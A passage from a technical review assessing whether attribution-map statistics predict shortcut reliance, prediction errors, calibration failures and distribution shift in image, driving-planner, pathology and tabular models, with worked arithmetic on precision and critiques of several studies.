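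Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on one set of classes, such as those of CIFAR-10, using two training algorithms and varying the depth, learning rate and other settings. To test transfer, they then trained a new linear output layer on classes the networks had never seen, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes differed markedly on the new ones. Low dimension and low utility consistently went with poor transfer, and these geometric measures correlated with transfer performance far more strongly than accuracy on the original classes, sparsity or covariance did.

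The formula suggests how two networks can look the same on familiar data but differ in this way. With two classes, $D=20$, $R=1$ and $\Psi=0.5$, the critical number is 40. Halving both the dimension $D$ and the utility $\Psi$ produces both warning signs but leaves the critical number at 40, so the original classes are exactly as separable as before.

The team then applied the measures to 20 architectures trained on ImageNet, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set with higher ImageNet accuracy. Where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they transferred better, so choosing by test accuracy would have picked the set that transferred worse.

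This is a stronger design than the learning-rate comparison, because the warning was useful where ordinary accuracy was uninformative or misleading. It also used 40 models that the team had not trained themselves. But the older and newer weights came from different training recipes, so the geometry might still reflect some feature of the recipe that also affects transfer.

Computing the measures takes only the original images and their class labels. The team learned whether high or low values indicate better transfer from the first set of experiments, where they knew how well each network transferred. Low dimension is therefore a fitted score on the small networks, and the ImageNet models are a fair test of it on new cases. None of the studies above gives an attribution statistic a comparable test.

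However, transfer to new classes differs from a shortcut that stops working. The new output layer can give no weight to a feature that is useless for the new classes, whereas a pneumonia network that relies on a metal token keeps its old output layer when it is used at another hospital. A low dimension might mean that the network has kept only the shortcut or only the lesion. Chou and colleagues interpret their result as overspecialisation and liken it to shortcut learning, but they didn't test planted shortcuts.

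Whether compression is a good or bad sign may also depend on the kind of shift. In the learning-rate experiments, the networks that resisted planted shortcuts had more compressible activations and better-separated classes. But networks with compressed representations did worse when transferred to new classes. The two teams measure compression differently, so the results don't strictly conflict, but treating compression as a warning could lead to rejecting the network that is safer against shortcuts. Chou and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in earlier work, where low-dimensional representations predicted good accuracy on familiar data and more diverse features helped under shift.

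### What a convincing comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would use networks with the same architecture and training recipe, including the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, but with different random starting weights and training data in which the shortcut predicts the label more or less strongly. The 100 spurious and 100 normal models that Cardozo and colleagues trained for each planted shortcut would be a good start. A researcher could compute each model's average entropy or Gini index on images without the shortcut and check whether the two groups differ.

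Ordinary accuracy is harder to hold fixed, since a network that uses a shortcut will often score higher on data that contain it. One solution is to compare only networks with similar ordinary accuracy. Another is to choose a task that can be solved completely using the core feature, so that networks with and without the shortcut both reach maximum accuracy. Either way, the attribution statistic would have to predict accuracy under shift better than ordinary accuracy and average confidence do.

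Random starts alone can produce enough variation for such a test. In the view task of Viviano and colleagues, the ten networks from masked training shared an architecture, a training procedure and a training set, yet the standard deviation of their AUROC was 0.16. A good statistic should rank those ten roughly by AUROC, but with only ten networks a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.31 for forty. Adding more test images makes each network's average more precise but doesn't lower these thresholds.

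The shortcuts should also vary in size, from a small tag to a background that fills the image. If models that rely on the tag have low entropy and models that rely on the background have high entropy, a study with only one of these shortcuts would appear to validate a rule that fails on the other. The researchers should decide whether low or high entropy counts as a warning before they look at the results. They should also set a threshold in advance, because someone with a single network to approve or reject has no others to rank it against.

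## Predicting errors and poor calibration on single inputs

Attribution statistics are easier to test on single predictions than on whole networks. If they can identify doubtful predictions, a hospital could send those radiographs to a person and leave the rest to the network.

A classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it picks, can already be used to predict errors without extra computation. An attribution statistic is worth computing only if it ranks inputs by their likelihood of error better than confidence does, or improves the ranking when combined with it. It would help most on inputs where a shortcut has made the network confident but wrong.

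### Masking the features with the highest attribution

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) proposes a replacement for the network's confidence that needs no labels, training data or second model. The metric is based on the idea that a trustworthy prediction should stay the same when a little of the evidence for it is removed.

The method first computes an attribution $A_j$ for each feature $x_j$. It then gives each feature the probability

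$$P_j=\frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k|A_k/x_k|}$$

and makes many copies of the input, resetting each feature to a blank baseline with that probability. The new confidence is the fraction of copies that the network still puts in the original class.

Jha and colleagues divide by $x_j$ to estimate how sensitive the output is to each feature. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zero, $A_j/x_j$ is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. This average can stay large even for a very confident network.

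The formula and the direction both follow from the design, so the method needs only a threshold to count as a label-free warning. However, it measures fragility, and a correct prediction can be fragile too. If all cells in the three 100-cell maps from earlier are equally bright, $P_j$ equals each cell's share of the attribution. If the models behind maps A (the tag) and B (the lesion) then change their answer whenever they lose one of their four main cells, both get a confidence of $(1-0.225)^4\approx 0.36$. The model behind map C spreads its attribution over 60 background cells. Each copy loses only one cell on average, so that model will almost always keep its answer and get the highest confidence of the three, close to 1.

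Jha and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Flagging every input with a new confidence of 0.85 or less would catch 81% of pictures of clothing and 74% of pictures from notMNIST, a set of letters, but would also flag 30% of ordinary digits.

These results don't establish that the method beats the network's own confidence. The team compared it with a calibrated version of that confidence on digits rotated by 50 degrees, but only plotted how much of the data fell at each confidence level. This plot can show which score is lower on difficult images, but not which one better separates right answers from wrong ones. That would require comparing the two scores on correct and incorrect predictions separately.

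### Gradients that keep changing during training

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, used the history of an attribution map instead of its final state. They saved $K$ copies of a network during training and computed the plain gradient map of each image with every copy. If $S_{t,i}$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ in copy $t$, and $\mu_i$ is its average over the copies, the score for an image with $N$ pixels is

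$$\mathrm{VoG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_{t,i}-\mu_i)^2$$

They then standardised the scores within each class. The idea is that the network's response settles early for easy images and keeps changing for hard ones.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the error rate rose with the score. The ranking also worked with gradients for the predicted class instead of the true one, so scoring a new image doesn't require a label.

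But whether high scores indicated errors depended on the stage of training. High scores went with errors when the team used only the last three epochs (passes through the training data), but with correct answers when they used only the first three. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that easy images dominate the weight updates at first and hard ones dominate later. On the CIFAR datasets, the early pattern appeared only when they lowered the learning rate. There is good reason to expect high scores to indicate errors late in training, but without labelled errors it would be hard to tell when "late" begins for a particular network.

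The score also seems weaker at picking out single images than its p-values suggest. In one experiment, the team shuffled 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, so the network had to memorise those images. The memorised images had an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the others, a highly significant difference with 50,000 images. But the standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.54, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the scores were roughly normal, the AUROC would be about 0.60.

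Unlike the digit study, this one directly compares the variance of gradients with the network's confidence. The variance was better on average at separating CIFAR-10 images from images of other datasets, but this result doesn't show whether it also finds more errors among ordinary images.

Variance of gradients was also tested on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because ImageNet classifiers are confident and wrong about them. Confidence is useless on such images, so another score could be especially valuable. Variance of gradients helped only slightly, with 30% of the images in the top quarter of scores and 24% in the bottom quarter.

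A shortcut makes an image easy to learn, so images that the network classifies by a shortcut could receive low scores and be mistaken for safe ones. Early in training, the apples with the lowest scores were disproportionately red, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a colour bias in the network. High scores might still identify the few images that contradict the shortcut, if the dataset contains any.

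### Attribution statistics in self-driving systems

ThirdEye (2022) warns of unreliable driving decisions using the entropy of attention maps, which show how a network weights parts of its input internally. INFORMER (2024) raises warnings in medical image diagnosis using the relationships between attribution maps. Yang and colleagues discuss both as forerunners of their own work, but object that attention need not reflect the evidence behind a decision. They don't mention whether either system gave better warnings than the network's own confidence.

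Their own study, which first appeared in May 2026, is the most direct test of whether attribution statistics predict errors on single inputs. It covers three self-driving planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. Each takes images from six cameras and plans the car's path for the next few seconds. The team ran them on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, without letting them control a car.

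A planned path has no class score to explain, so the team measured how far the path moved when they hid parts of the images. Let $\hat y$ be the path planned from the full images, $\hat y(S)$ the path when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $\hat y(V\setminus S)$ the path when only those regions are hidden. A set of regions is a good explanation if it has a high value of

$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\lVert\hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert$$

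where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two terms. A search adds regions one by one, always choosing the one that raises $F$ most, and each region's attribution is the amount by which it raised $F$. To save time, the search ranks groups of neighbouring regions first and then the regions within each group.

From each set of six maps, the team computed the attribution entropy, the average spatial variance within a camera image, and the Gini index of the six cameras' total attribution. They compared these statistics with two kinds of failure, trajectory error and collisions. Trajectory error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. A collision means the planned path overlaps an annotated obstacle at some point.

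The three statistics were combined using regression weights fitted separately for each planner. The table gives results from the first version of the paper, as AUROC for collisions. For "new scenes", the weights were fitted on 80% of the scenes and tested on the other 20%, and the results are averaged over 20 random splits.

| Statistic | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
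| Spatial variance | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cross-camera Gini index | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All three combined | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All three combined, new scenes | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| All three combined, RISE maps | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The combined score clearly contains some information about collisions, even on new scenes. It is less informative about trajectory error, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 for each planner. The three statistics hardly correlate with one another, so each adds information to the combined score.

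The best single statistic differs between planners and can change with the attribution method. For GenAD, it was spatial variance with Yang and colleagues' own maps, but the Gini index with maps from RISE, a random-masking method. They attribute the weaker RISE results to less faithful maps. They could have tested this explanation with EAGLE, a slower search whose maps were more faithful than their own, but they used it only to compare faithfulness and running time.

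### Labelled errors set the weights and the direction

Yang and colleagues fitted the combined score's weights using known errors. There are only three weights, so overfitting is a minor worry, and the results on new scenes confirm this. But those scenes came from the same dataset and planner as the fitting scenes. The team could have fitted the weights on two planners and tested them on the third to see whether the score works for a planner without labelled errors.

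Nobody has to mark failures to measure trajectory error, since the recording contains the path that the human took. But for a recorded human drive, the team can also calculate the error directly and doesn't need to predict it. Once the planner is driving, there is no human path to compare with or to refit the weights on.

Labels are also needed to tell whether high or low values of each single statistic signal risk. Yang and colleagues regard concentrated attribution as risky, so they expected low entropy, low spatial variance and a high Gini index to be warning signs. In their tables, however, they aligned the signs so that larger values always mean more risk. An AUROC of 0.72 for entropy could therefore mean that low entropy goes with collisions, as they expected, or that high entropy does and they reversed the sign, changing an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.72. Even the number of objects in the scene,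 which they included only as a control, has an AUROC above 0.5 for every planner.

The team reports that each statistic kept its sign when they switched to RISE maps, which is reassuring, but they don't report what the signs were. When discussing uses of their method, they describe the risky pattern as reliance that is "concentrated, spatially diffuse, or unevenly distributed across views". "Spatially diffuse" suggests that high spatial variance indicated risk, the opposite of what they had predicted. This matters most for GenAD, where spatial variance was the best statistic. Someone with a fourth planner and no labelled errors would not know which statistic to trust or, for at least one of them, whether high or low values indicated risk.

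### Speed, scene complexity and other simple predictors

Yang and colleagues tested whether attribution statistics predict collisions only because busy scenes produce both unusual maps and bad plans. They measured how many objects were visible, how widely the objects were spread and how unevenly they were divided among the cameras. A model fitted to these three controls had an AUROC for collisions of 0.55 to 0.64, well below the 0.77 for the attribution statistics, so the number and layout of objects can't account for the result.

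They tried ten further controls, including the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles. For UniAD, speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.40 with trajectory error, compared with 0.30 for the three attribution statistics together. Faster cars cover more ground, so the same mistake produces a larger error in metres. Adding the attribution statistics to the ten controls raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.48, which suggests that the statistics contain some information that speed does not.

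The results for the other planners are harder to trust. For GenAD, the model fitted to all ten controls predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.48, which is worse than guessing, while speed alone reached 0.65. A fitted model should rarely do worse than one of its own inputs on the data used to fit it, so something may have gone wrong with the fit. I would therefore not conclude that the controls carry little information about GenAD's collisions.

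The study also does not compare the three statistics with the planner's own uncertainty. A simple measure of that uncertainty would have taken little extra computation, because the attribution search already runs the planner many times with parts of the images hidden. The average distance that the path moves in those runs measures how fragile the plan is. The three statistics leave this information out, since they use only each region's share of the attribution and not its absolute size. If the average movement predicted collisions as well as the three statistics do, there would be no need to compute entropy.

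The method is also slow. It took 174 to 1,270 seconds (about 3 to 21 minutes) per sample to explain a plan for the next few seconds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet monitor a car in real time. For now, it could help engineers choose which past plans to review.

### Precision when bad cases are rare

Such a review would be more useful if more of the flagged samples were really bad. In guidance on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish recall, the share of bad cases that a detector catches, from precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common bad cases are, but recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC don't.

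Yang and colleagues defined bad cases as the 10% of samples with the largest trajectory errors. For BridgeAD, flagging the 20% of new samples with the highest scores caught 62% of the bad cases at a precision of 31%. In 1,000 samples, this means flagging 200, of which 62 are bad cases and 138 are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is 138 out of the 900 samples that are not bad cases, or 15.3%.

Now suppose that only 1% of samples are bad, and that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Of 1,000 samples, 10 are bad and the score catches about 6 of them. It also flags 15.3% of the 990 good ones, which is about 152. Only about 4% of the alarms are then correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad cases, $r$ the recall and $q$ the false-alarm rate,

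$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+q(1-\pi)}$$

If one sample in 1,000 is bad, precision falls to 0.4%, or one correct alarm in 250.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much here. The table applies the formula to the three thresholds that the team reports for BridgeAD.

| Share of samples flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 10% are bad | Precision if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
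| 5% | 17% | 3.7% | 34% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 42% | 6.4% | 42% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 62% | 15.3% | 31% | 3.9% |

For BridgeAD, precision was lower in the top 5% of scores than in the top 10%, although one would expect it to be best among the highest scores. This may be noise, because the uncertainty is large (plus or minus 26 percentage points for the top 5%). For UniAD and GenAD, precision was between 40% and 44% at both thresholds. If 1% of samples were bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.4%, about a tenth of its present value, to keep precision at 31% and recall at 62%.

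The assumption that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same may be too pessimistic, because the combined score was better at finding extreme errors than moderate ones. For the BridgeAD planner on new scenes, its AUROC was 0.68 when the worst 30% counted as bad, 0.72 for the worst 20% and 0.81 for the worst 10%. The other two planners showed the same trend. The worst 1% might be even easier to find. This would be easy to check on the existing data, but the answer would be imprecise with so few bad cases.

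The same arithmetic applies to attribution-based confidence. If 1% of the inputs to the digit network were pictures of clothing, a threshold of 0.85 would catch 81% of them, but fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct. This can still be acceptable when checking an alarm takes little effort, such as a second look at a scanned form, but it would be too unreliable to justify braking a car.

### Poor calibration with unchanged maps

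Calibration error can't be measured on a single input, because one prediction is either right or wrong. A statistic can at most indicate that a group of predictions, such as those for one hospital's slides, has become badly calibrated.

Some calibration problems leave no trace in these statistics. If a map explains a raw class score, temperature scaling divides every gradient by the same constant $T$, so the share of attribution in each cell becomes

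$$\frac{|a_i|/T}{\sum_j|a_j|/T}=\frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j|a_j|}=p_i$$

and nothing changes. Map A keeps its entropy of 2.03 and its Gini index of 0.86 whatever $T$ is, while the calibration error can go from excellent to terrible. Rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap with the original map also stay at 1. These statistics can therefore warn of poor calibration only if it happens to accompany some other change in the model.

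In a large benchmark from August 2026, *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues looked for such a link in practice. They tested 16 methods that let a network adjust itself to unlabelled images from a new hospital, plus a baseline that changes nothing, on five networks. The images were lymph-node tissue from five hospitals and a separate set of bowel tissue. Repeating each combination with different random seeds gave 2,958 runs.

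For each run, they compared the attribution maps before and after adaptation with a stability index:

$$\mathrm{ESI}=\tfrac16\big(\mathrm{SSIM}+\cos+\rho'+\mathrm{IoU}+(1-\mathrm{KL})+(1-\mathrm{EMD})\big)$$

The first four terms measure how similar the two maps are: structural similarity, cosine similarity, rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap of the top 20% of cells. KL measures how much the two distributions of attribution differ, and EMD measures how far attribution would have to move to turn one map into the other. Both are also rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An index of 1 means the map did not change. Unrelated maps score well above 0, partly because a rank correlation of zero counts as 0.5.

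The table shows average results for six of the methods. The first three change only how the system turns features from the main body of the network (the backbone) into predictions. The other three change the backbone itself.

| Method | Backbone | Stability index | Change in AUROC | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | Frozen | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |
| LAME | Frozen | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
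| SICL | Frozen | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| CoTTA | Adapted | 0.900 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Tent | Adapted | 0.849 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| BN-Adapt | Adapted | 0.786 | −0.016 | +0.010 |

A warning based on unstable maps would have flagged CoTTA and Tent, which did no harm on average, and missed T3A, which did the most harm. Bahumanya and colleagues also counted silent calibration failures, in which AUROC changed by less than 0.02 but calibration error rose by more than 0.05. They found 54, including 31 from LAME and 20 from T3A, so the maps were unchanged in 51 of the 54 cases.

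Those maps were stable by construction. LAME smooths the predictions of similar images, and T3A replaces the classifier's class weights with templates built from images that it classified confidently. Neither method changes the backbone, and Bahumanya and colleagues acknowledge that perfect stability is partly to be expected. Anyone who monitors only the maps would miss these failures, but the failures are little evidence of whether maps tend to change when adaptation damages the backbone.

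The perfect score in the T3A result is also odd. Integrated Gradients maps depend on the class weights as well as the backbone, so a map of the adapted prediction should have changed at least slightly. The score suggests that the team computed the maps with the original class weights. If so, the maps explained an output that the adapted system no longer gives, and a statistic computed on the new output might have detected the change.

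The overall correlation has a similar weakness. After controlling for the change in AUROC, the rank correlation between the stability index and the change in calibration error was only 0.089, with more stable maps going with slightly larger increases in calibration error. But in three of the five networks, the team let adaptation alter only the last normalisation blocks and the output layer, and the average index there was at least 0.997. In the other two, four of the 17 methods left the backbone unchanged. That leaves about 1,090 runs, or 37% of the total, in which the maps could change much. A correlation within those runs would be a fairer test.

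One result in the benchmark does favour monitoring the maps. The KL difference between the maps before and after adaptation had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the size of the change in AUROC. Bahumanya and colleagues suggest logging a stability index as a label-free check on whether an adapted network still uses the same evidence as the original. This check treats the original network as a trusted reference, so the index will stay high if both networks rely on a hospital's staining colour.

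## Monitoring distribution shift through changes in attribution

Operators can also use attributions to detect possible problems in a model that is already in use. They compute attributions on reference data, where they believe the model works, and on new unlabelled data, then test whether the two sets of attributions differ. Here the network stays fixed and the data change, whereas in the benchmark of test-time adaptation the network changed. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024), monitoring tools from Amazon and Google include this feature and treat changing attributions as a sign that performance may be falling.

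Such an alarm means that the data, or the model's reliance on them, have changed since the reference period. A model that has relied on a hospital tag from the start also relied on it in the reference data, so its attributions look normal. The alarm can't sound until the tag stops being correlated with the disease, and it may not sound even then.

### Training a classifier to tell attributions apart

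Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, developed a way to monitor tabular data for distribution shift through changes in attribution. The method computes a vector $S(f,x)$ of SHAP scores, one per feature, for each reference input and each new input. It then trains a second model $g$, often a logistic regression, to predict which set a vector came from. The test statistic is the AUROC of $g$ on held-out vectors, which is about 0.5 if $g$ can't distinguish the two sets. Mougan Navarro calls a difference between the two sets of vectors an explanation shift. A higher AUROC always means a larger change, so the method doesn't need failure labels to determine whether high or low values indicate a shift, but it does need trustworthy reference data.

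An example adapted from the thesis shows how monitoring attributions differs from monitoring predictions. Suppose a model predicts a household's yearly energy bill, in thousands of dollars, by adding its cooling and heating costs. In the cold reference region, cooling costs between 0 and 1 and heating between 1 and 2, with all values equally likely. In the hot new region, the ranges are swapped. Each SHAP score is the feature's value minus its reference average, which is 0.5 for cooling and 1.5 for heating.

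| House | Cooling | Heating | Predicted bill | Attribution to cooling | Attribution to heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference region | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| New region | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | +1.1 | −1.2 |

The predicted bills have the same distribution in both regions, so monitoring predictions alone would not detect the shift. But attribution to cooling ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 in the reference region and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the new one, so $g$ reaches an AUROC of 1. A real change triggers this alarm, but the change is harmless because the model still predicts every bill correctly.

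Two inputs with different predictions must have different SHAP attribution vectors, because each input's scores add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

The main advantage of monitoring attributions rather than inputs is that changes in features the model ignores don't cause false alarms. Suppose the data also contained house numbers, and these were higher in the new region. A test on the inputs would flag the change, but the attributions for house numbers would stay at 0 because the model doesn't use them.

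Attributions can also make a change easier to find. In one experiment, the target was the product of two features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, tests on each feature separately found no difference ($p=0.33$ and $p=0.60$), but the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. The attributions shifted because the product of two standardised features averages 0 when they are uncorrelated and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.2. SHAP splits the product between the features, so the average attribution to each rises by about 0.1.

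However, for a fixed model and baseline, attributions are a function of the inputs, so their distribution can't shift unless the inputs' distribution does. A flexible enough classifier trained on both features together would find the same shift. In a similar experiment with a range of correlations, the explanation-shift statistic correlated at 0.99 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.18 for a classifier trained on inputs. That comparison probably understates how well the shift can be detected from inputs. If this classifier was also a logistic regression, it would mainly have detected changes in the features' averages, which stayed the same.

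The advantage disappeared on real data. Mougan Navarro trained income models on data that excluded one ethnic group, then gradually added that group to the new data. The explanation-shift statistic correlated with the group's share at 0.98, and an ordinary feature-by-feature test on the inputs correlated at 0.99. When the group made up half of the new data, the AUROC of $g$ was only between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the income model and detector. Mougan Navarro acknowledges that the method can't predict a loss of accuracy.

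### Changed attributions and lost accuracy

Comparing only the ranking of features is a weaker test. In the income experiment, a ranking measure from Amazon's tool correlated with the new group's share at 0.81 for boosted decision trees and 0.37 for logistic regression. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to the test data of models trained on datasets such as criminal records and credit applications. They found that the top features and their order could stay the same while accuracy collapsed and false positives rose for protected groups.

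A ranking can miss this because it discards the size of the scores. If three features have average absolute attributions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and noise doubles all of them, the ranking stays the same. A classifier trained on the full vectors might still detect the change, so Zafar and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against rankings than against attribution monitoring in general.

Decker and colleagues try to connect the change to performance directly. Their method first uses optimal transport, which pairs new inputs with reference inputs so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. It assumes that each new input $x$ has the same label as its partner $\tilde x$, so the partner's known label $\tilde y$ gives an estimate of the loss. It then restores some features to the partner's values. If $K$ is the set of features left as they are in the new input, the estimated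 loss is

$$v(K)=\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_K,\tilde x_{\bar K}),\,\tilde y\big)$$

where $\bar K$ contains the restored features. The score of a feature is the average rise in loss when its shift is added, over all orders in which the shifts could be added.

Suppose dirt on a camera lens affects both halves of an image. The loss is 0.1 with both halves restored, 0.7 with only the left half dirty, 0.1 with only the right half dirty, and 0.9 with both dirty. Adding the left half's dirt raises the loss by 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.7. The right half's score is 0.1, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.8.

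To test the scores, the team corrupted images with fog, spatter and similar effects, then measured whether restoring the highest-scoring regions really improved performance. On chest radiographs, the correlation between score and improvement was between 0.25 and 0.79, depending on the corruption. For a baseline that simply measures how much each region's ordinary attribution changed, it was between −0.01 and 0.08. On digits the baseline did better, with up to 0.32, but it was still well below their method. So a large change in attribution to a region says little about whether the change in that region did any harm. (This tests which regions matter, not whether an alarm for the whole dataset would coincide with a loss of accuracy.)

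Another experiment used a network trained to recognise spoken digits from men's voices only. As the share of women in the test data rose, the frequencies that distinguish men's and women's voices accounted for a larger share of the score. The baseline hardly responded. The method was much less convincing on tabular data with missing values, where its correlation with the actual rise in loss was 0.12 or lower for seven of eight combinations of dataset and model.

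The assumption about labels matters most for shortcuts. Decker and colleagues prove that if the label probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between paired inputs, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated loss is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true loss. When the shift is dirt on a lens, $\varepsilon$ is small because the dirt doesn't change what is in front of the camera. But if a new hospital tagged healthy patients, and the tag largely determined the pairing, the method would pair a tagged healthy patient with a tagged sick one and count the network's wrong answer as correct.

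### Whether attributions change before the model fails

An alarm is more useful if it sounds before performance falls. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested whether an attribution-based alarm does this for models that classify graphs, such as networks of transactions. Each model gave a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the true one about 90% of the time. The alarm tracked how much importance the model still gave to the structures it had relied on in the reference data. Szandala and Raczkowski registered their predictions for six kinds of drift in advance, then ran each kind 30 times over 130 time steps.

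In three kinds of gradual drift, the alarm came a median of 8 to 13 steps before the guarantee failed. In a fourth, it came 14 steps late, and an early warning required a second measure, added after this result was seen. When the relevant structures collapsed suddenly, the alarm came one step late. When only the background of the graphs became denser, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the original alarm never went off, although the second measure responded.

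Early warning depended on whether the model had a fallback. If a model can use either of two structures and the first slowly disappears, importance moves to the second while the predictions are still right. Before any drift, Szandala and Raczkowski measured each model's accuracy without the first structure. Models above a preset accuracy threshold gave a median warning of 14 to 29 steps in the three successful kinds of drift. Models below it had a median of −3.5 steps, so they typically gave no early warning.

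This is a problem for shortcut detection because a network that relies entirely on a tag has no other features to fall back on. Its attribution therefore won't shift elsewhere while its answers are still right.

A simpler monitor compared how many connections the nodes had. When both monitors had thresholds that avoided false alarms on a harmless change, it gave a median warning of 8 steps over all the runs, compared with 3 for the attribution alarm. The simpler monitor also detected the denser background. But on real transaction networks without drift, the attribution alarm was the only measure with no false alarms in 15 runs.

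### Abnormal gradients on unfamiliar images

The methods so far compare whole datasets. *GAIA* (2023) instead flags single images that belong to none of the classes the network knows. One version, GAIA-Z, counts how many positions in a network's feature maps have a non-zero gradient. For a feature map $A^k$ with $W\times H$ positions and a class score $S_c$, it computes

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j):\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\neq 0\Big\}\Big|$$

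and combines the values as $\sqrt{\sum_k\epsilon_k^2}$. Familiar images leave many gradients at exactly zero, and unfamiliar ones leave far fewer, so dispersed attribution is the warning sign here. The other version, GAIA-A, looks for unusually large average gradients, similar to the weights that Grad-CAM uses.

Neither version needs training data or examples of unfamiliar images when it runs. The heatmaps in Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come from a network trained on such examples. But the GAIA team first saw the pattern in images they already knew were unfamiliar. For ImageNet, they also used only the last block of layers, which gave the best result of the six choices they report. So the score isn't strictly label-free, even though it has no adjustable settings.

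The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images. The CIFAR results are for a ResNet-34. ReAct and ASH modify a network's internal activations and don't use attribution.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 50.6% | 82.8% | 77.0% |
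| ReAct | 26.8% | 74.5% | 57.7% |
| ASH | 26.4% | 80.7% | 32.2% |
| GAIA-A | 12.7% | 69.0% | 37.4% |
| GAIA-Z | 3.3% | 29.1% | 52.9% |

GAIA-Z was far ahead on the small CIFAR images, but ASH did better than both versions of GAIA on ImageNet. GAIA also does worse on vision transformers, where attribution is harder.

*GradPCA* (2025), a newer gradient-based method, uses both versions of GAIA as baselines. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) reports a miss rate of about 35% for DICE, which discards a network's less important weights, on the same four sets of unfamiliar images that GAIA used with ImageNet. GAIA-A's miss rate was similar, at 37%, though the networks may differ. So attribution gradients have no clear advantage over other signals on large images.

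Even a perfect detector of this kind would be of limited use against shortcuts. A tagged radiograph of a healthy patient combines a familiar kind of image with a familiar tag, so it need not register as abnormal in a network trained on thousands of tagged films.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

One can also estimate a model's accuracy on new data directly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple method that uses only the model's confidence. On labelled reference data, it finds the confidence threshold below which the share of predictions equals the error rate. On new data, the share below that threshold is the estimated error rate. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of the reference data, and 10% of its predictions there have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of its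 predictions at a new hospital fall below 0.7, its estimated accuracy there is 75%.

On new collections and artistic versions of ImageNet photographs, these estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for the model's average confidence. They were much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar varieties of known classes, with average errors between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four datasets. Any attribution-based monitor meant to predict accuracy should have to beat this method, which needs no attribution maps.

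The method can work even when a model partly relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues prove this for a linear model with one core feature and one shortcut. For example, suppose the lesion contributes between 0.1 and 1.1 towards the right answer, with all values equally likely, and the tag contributes 0.6 towards whichever answer it favours. When lesion and tag agree, the model is right with a margin of at least 0.7. When they conflict, the margin ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model is wrong in half of these cases.

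If 10% of the reference patients have conflicting cues, the error rate is 5%. The threshold then falls at a margin of 0.25 in either direction, because half of the conflicting cases lie within that margin. If conflicts rise to 50% at a new hospital, the true and estimated error rates are both 25%. The method works here because conflicts always make the model less confident.

The estimate becomes inaccurate if the lesions also become fainter. If they contribute only between 0.1 and 0.6, the model gets every conflicting case wrong, and its error rate is 50%. But half of the conflicting cases still lie within the threshold, so the estimate stays at 25%.

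### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

Garg and colleagues also prove that this kind of problem affects every method. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled reference data and the new inputs, no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy unless some assumption fixes how the new labels depend on the new inputs.

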